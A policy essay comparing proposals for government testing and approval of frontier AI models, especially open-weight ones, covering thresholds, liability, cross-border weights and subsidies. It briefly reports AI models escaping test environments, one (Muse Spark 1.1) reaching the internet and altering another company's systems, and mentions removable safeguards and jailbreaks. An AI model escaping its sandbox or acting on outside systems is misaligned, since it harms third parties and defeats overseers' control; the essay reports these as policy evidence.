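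In June, Anthropic (2026) had set out a fuller plan in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A developer would have to test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would then examine the models and publish an opinion of the developer's risk assessment. If the risk was too high, a government agency could fine the developer or stop it from deploying more models. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. The framework suggests that, to prevent abuse of this power, the agency might have to go to court and might be allowed to act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk.

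Anthropic later circulated a narrower draft bill in Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim also said the draft might even make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today.

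The word "imminent" is an especially poor fit for open models because harm from published weights may come months later, after someone has adapted them. Officials could find it hard to prove an imminent danger before release, the only time when blocking the model would fully work.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a different plan on 14 July. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standards body similar to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. It would work as follows:

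1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "frontier-class".
2. Developers of such models voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and national laboratories.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.

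The rule could cover open and closed models from any country, but models below the frontier would be exempt. Most board members would be independent experts, and the board would also include representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Google sells access to its closed Gemini models and publishes the smaller, open Gemma models, so it would have interests on both sides of the rule.

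### OpenAI's position

OpenAI signed the July letter, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI told Axios it wanted open source to develop within a national framework but did not explain how that would work.

OpenAI gave more detail in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief of global affairs, called for compulsory national rules based on what models can do. The rules would apply to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems. Lehane also wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". In Lehane's view, most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response.

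These positions are compatible as long as open models stay well behind the best closed ones. That assumption became weaker in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the hacking ability of a leading closed model from June. Lehane did not explain what should happen to an open model that reaches the frontier and fails its tests.

OpenAI's earlier blueprint for federal rules left similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that it gave far more detail on how federal law should override state law than on the thresholds, measurements and assessors the system would depend on. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and offer the technology to countries and companies that follow them.

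### "A DMV for AI"

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to any approval agency. In August, he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American state offices that license drivers and are notorious for long queues. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his argument that models would wait in line for approval while Chinese developers faced no such limits, and that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". He also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules only large companies can easily follow.

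Amodei replied that Anthropic's proposals usually exempt smaller companies or less capable models, and aim to slow frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. Kahn added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

The delay would matter to open developers, though probably less than Sacks suggests. Hassabis's 30 days match the maximum in the voluntary federal review, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A 30-day review would be longer than the delays before the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out, but much of it could happen before the announcement. If closed developers had to wait as long, the gap between open and closed models would not widen.

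Frequent updates would be a bigger problem. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, so a full review of each version would take up half the time between releases. A regulator could reserve the full review for updates that score much higher on a quick test.

Kahn's comparison with restaurants also leaves out part of the complaint. A restaurant that fails an inspection can clean its kitchen and reopen, but an open developer can't monitor private copies of its model, however much it spends.

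### The case against precaution

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, broadens this complaint, arguing that closed developers can comply with licences, export controls and uncertain liability rules much more easily than open developers because they control their models. It adds that a developer that crosses a computing threshold suddenly faces duties that regulators and courts interpret in very different ways. If open developers respond by staying below the threshold, everyone who needs the best models will have to rent them from a few companies.

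The commentary therefore recommends allowing open release by default. Governments should restrict a model only when it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce, and only with reasonably reliable evidence. Other parties can also reduce the risk, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Even so, the commentary accepts that governments could require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with CAISI or AISI, and record the reasons for their decision. It therefore disagrees with Amodei mostly about who makes the final decision after the tests.

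One of its premises now looks outdated. It stated in August 2025 that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages, but a year later testers found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. The premise is harder to reject for biology, where there is still little public evidence.

### The case for including open models in government review

MacCarthy argues that any good reason for the government to review closed models applies to open ones too. A testing company set up a security test incorrectly, which allowed Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 to reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, from review just because Meta made a business decision to publish its weights. Researchers also reported that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, although it did not enter anyone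 else's systems.

Critics reply that safeguards on open models are pointless because people can remove them, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. This understates the difference, because the provider of a closed model can monitor its fine-tuning service and shut it down. But MacCarthy's argument works well for accidents. A business that runs an open agent does not want it to attack strangers, so the business benefits if the developer has already found and corrected that behaviour. To assess deliberate misuse, the reviewers would need worst-case tests.

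Several groups in Congress want a larger government role, although they have mostly published outlines rather than bills:

- Senate negotiators discussed a legal duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and a government power to block unsafe ones. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that companies could challenge a block in court, and that negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests.
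- Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework that looks to a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).
- Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act, with outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), makes no distinction between open and closed models.

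Civil society groups want to go further than most of the companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for the government rather than AI companies to set binding standards, and for independent audits to be compulsory.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What triggers the rule | Who tests | What follows from failure | Who is exempt |
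|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter (Microsoft) | Demonstrated harm | Developers and researchers in general | Protections aimed at that harm | Everyone, since there is no approval rule |
| AI Frontiers | Frontier ability, if a rule is needed at all | Outside evaluators | The developer records its reasons and normally decides for itself | Developers behind the frontier |
| Hassabis | Benchmark scores | A standards body with federal agencies | No US deployment, once the tests are compulsory | All models below the frontier |
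| June framework (Anthropic) | More than 10²⁵ training calculations, plus high AI revenue or research spending | The developer and an independent evaluator | Fines, a block on further models, or limits on existing ones | Smaller developers |
| OpenAI (Lehane) | Frontier ability | Independent assessors | Development slows or stops under shared standards | Start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier |
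| MacCarthy | High ability, open or closed | A government-supervised review | A ban that hosting sites and cloud companies must follow | No exemption for open weights |
| Senate talks (Stan) | The most advanced abilities | Still in dispute | The government may block release, subject to the courts | Less advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs) | Frontier ability | The developer, with outside checks | Civil penalties, or an emergency order to stop | Models below the frontier |

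### Can one standard be neutral?

A regulator can test a model with its protections in place or test what the weights can do without them. Anthropic's framework takes the first approach, since its test is whether models "as deployed" are too dangerous after "taking active safeguards into account". A model with good filters and monitoring might pass this test if it is closed but fail if its weights are open, because an attacker can run it without those protections.

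The second approach would ignore protections that work, although it seems more even-handed. Suppose a model could seriously help an amateur make a weapon, but its developer's filters stop nearly every attempt. Rejecting the closed service because the model is dangerous without filters would deprive millions of harmless users of it for little benefit, though it would be worse to approve the open version because the closed one is safe.

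A rule can therefore set the same limit on the remaining danger for open and closed models, though the limit will not be equally easy for both to meet. This is a defensible kind of neutrality if regulators examine closed developers' claims as sceptically as open developers'. They would have to account for jailbreaks that get past filters and the chance that someone steals the weights, and give open developers credit for lasting protections, such as leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

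For models near the danger limit, the result would partly be an open-weights policy, even if Congress called it something else. Lehane's wish to avoid such a policy is realistic only for models well below the limit.

### Thresholds for universities and small firms

Lawmakers can choose which models to cover based on computing power, the developer's size or the model's abilities. Computing power is the easiest to check before training begins. According to the law firm Cravath, regulators use it as a rough measure of how advanced a model is. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but warned that the law's computing threshold might miss some powerful models.

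A computing threshold spares almost all academic work. If a university trains a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens, it uses about:

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² calculations

That is about 1/120 of the 10²⁵ in Anthropic's framework. The rule is more likely to miss a company that downloads a strong model and trains it much more on dangerous tasks. Extra training turned Kimi K3 into the much stronger K3.1 Pro, and a rule that counted only the later training could miss a change of that size.

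Anthropic's framework also exempts developers with no more than $500 million in annual AI revenue and no more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. This spares small firms paperwork, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's income, and a company that gives its weights away may earn very little. The exemption also conflicts with Amodei's later demand for tests of "all sufficiently capable models". The exemption is easier to justify for small closed developers, because a regulator that finds a problem can still have the service shut down.

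A threshold based on a model's abilities fits the danger better. Hassabis would measure ability with benchmarks and regularly update the qualifying scores. If those scores rise as quickly as the best closed models improve, open models that stay a few months behind may never reach them. A limit fixed at a set level of danger would eventually apply to those open models too.

As training becomes cheaper, smaller organisations will eventually be able to reach a fixed limit. If a university produced a dangerous model, the government could pay for the tests instead of waiving them. A short, cheap screening test could spare other developers the full tests, provided the testers first removed the model's refusals.

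### Weights that cross borders

A national approval rule works best on the country's own developers before they publish. The United States could stop Meta from releasing a model, but not China's Moonshot. Hassabis would use access to the American market as an incentive for foreign developers to comply. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why foreign companies would submit to American approval, and noted that China prefers a global organisation open to all countries. The incentive is also weaker for a developer that gives its weights away than for one that sells subscriptions to Americans.

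The government could instead act against the companies that distribute and run foreign models. MacCarthy argues that a ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud providers, leaving dangerous models available only through the equivalent of the dark web. The technology writer Tony Peng objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, an argument that has not stopped governments from banning guns.

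The evidence from hosting sites supports a position between the two, since Civitai's ban made models of real people harder to find but did not eliminate them. A ban on very large language models would work better against amateurs, who rarely have the machines to run them, than against an organised group that could rent machines abroad. In cybersecurity, the ban would also hurt American defenders, who would lose a tool that foreign attackers kept. That harm would be smaller for a model whose main danger was biological.

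Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is possible because it would serve China too. MacCarthy adds that the United States gives up a bargaining chip by leaving open models out of its own review.

### Who is liable for a derivative model?

A court might hold a model's original developer, the person who modified it or the person who used it responsible for harm. According to AI Frontiers, lawmakers in California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts, Vermont and elsewhere have tried to define or extend developers' liability when other people misuse or change their models. By August 2025, people had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models. Neither company could check every derivative of its models, and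 full liability for every copy would make open release very hard to insure.

Developers should bear some responsibility for what happens after release. They know that people will remove a model's refusals, so a developer that never tested how its model behaves without them has ignored an obvious risk. Someone who deliberately trains a released model to attack networks is more clearly to blame for the added skill. A hosting site has a smaller role, but could reasonably become liable if it keeps distributing a model after someone has shown it to be dangerous.

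Proposals differ on whether passing an official test should protect a developer from lawsuits. Anthropic's framework would not give developers immunity for complying. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights. A safe harbor usually gives legal protection to those who meet set conditions. In October a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

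A safe harbour would give open developers the certainty that AI Frontiers says they lack, but if its test were weak, it would also protect careless developers. A compromise could shield developers from liability only for changes to their models that thorough worst-case testing would not have predicted.

For the worst harms, lawsuits cannot replace testing. The victim would have to show which model the attacker had used, and a private copy may leave no record. A small developer could never pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of liability would do little to make it more careful.

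### Who gains power from an approval rule?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle certification. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) noted that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder. Lehane replies that the frontier laboratories now write their own rules, so public standards would reduce their power. A rule could both constrain the largest companies and keep new competitors out.

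Who pays the testers could affect how strict they are. Industry would provide most of the money for Hassabis's standards body. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, would supervise the body. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's June framework suggested better arrangements: paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated evaluators at random.

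Government testing avoids that conflict but gives officials a power they could misuse. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, and Kahn reported that this revived British worries about depending on American AI. An agency with a vague power to block releases could favour a friendly company or punish a critic. Published criteria and quick court appeals would make such abuse harder. Developers of open models need this protection most, since people abroad may depend on open weights because no government can switch them off.

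How much an approval rule concentrates power also depends on how many models it blocks. A hospital that wants to summarise records privately rarely needs the most capable models, so a rule covering only those models would leave it plenty of choice. Researchers who study the newest models and companies that compete directly with the leading laboratories would lose more. Amodei adds that open weights only partly spread power, because running them takes expensive computing.

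### Paying for safer open models

Governments could also use money to make safer open models more attractive. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The developer would receive the money only after delivering such a model, and the government would take no shares in the company. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. Federal agencies could also prefer secure American open models where they need to run AI on their own machines, and developers of closed models could sell open-model developers the right to train on the closed models' answers.

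Some open developers say that investors are reluctant to fund products that developers give away, and the plan addresses this problem. It could also pay for expensive safeguards such as careful data filtering. Hedlin also sees a diplomatic benefit. If both the United States and China published frontier open models, they could accept matching limits, and China would have less reason to see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry.

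Congress is already moving to promote American open models, with an emphasis on competition. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would encourage the use of these models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

Hedlin's subsidies would not stop another developer from publishing a more dangerous model, and users might prefer that model if the safer one were less capable. The government would also need a safety standard before it could pay anyone for meeting it, and, as with the compulsory tests, nobody has agreed on thresholds for open weights. However, a mistake in the standard would do less harm under Hedlin's plan, because a developer that failed would lose a payment rather than the right to publish.
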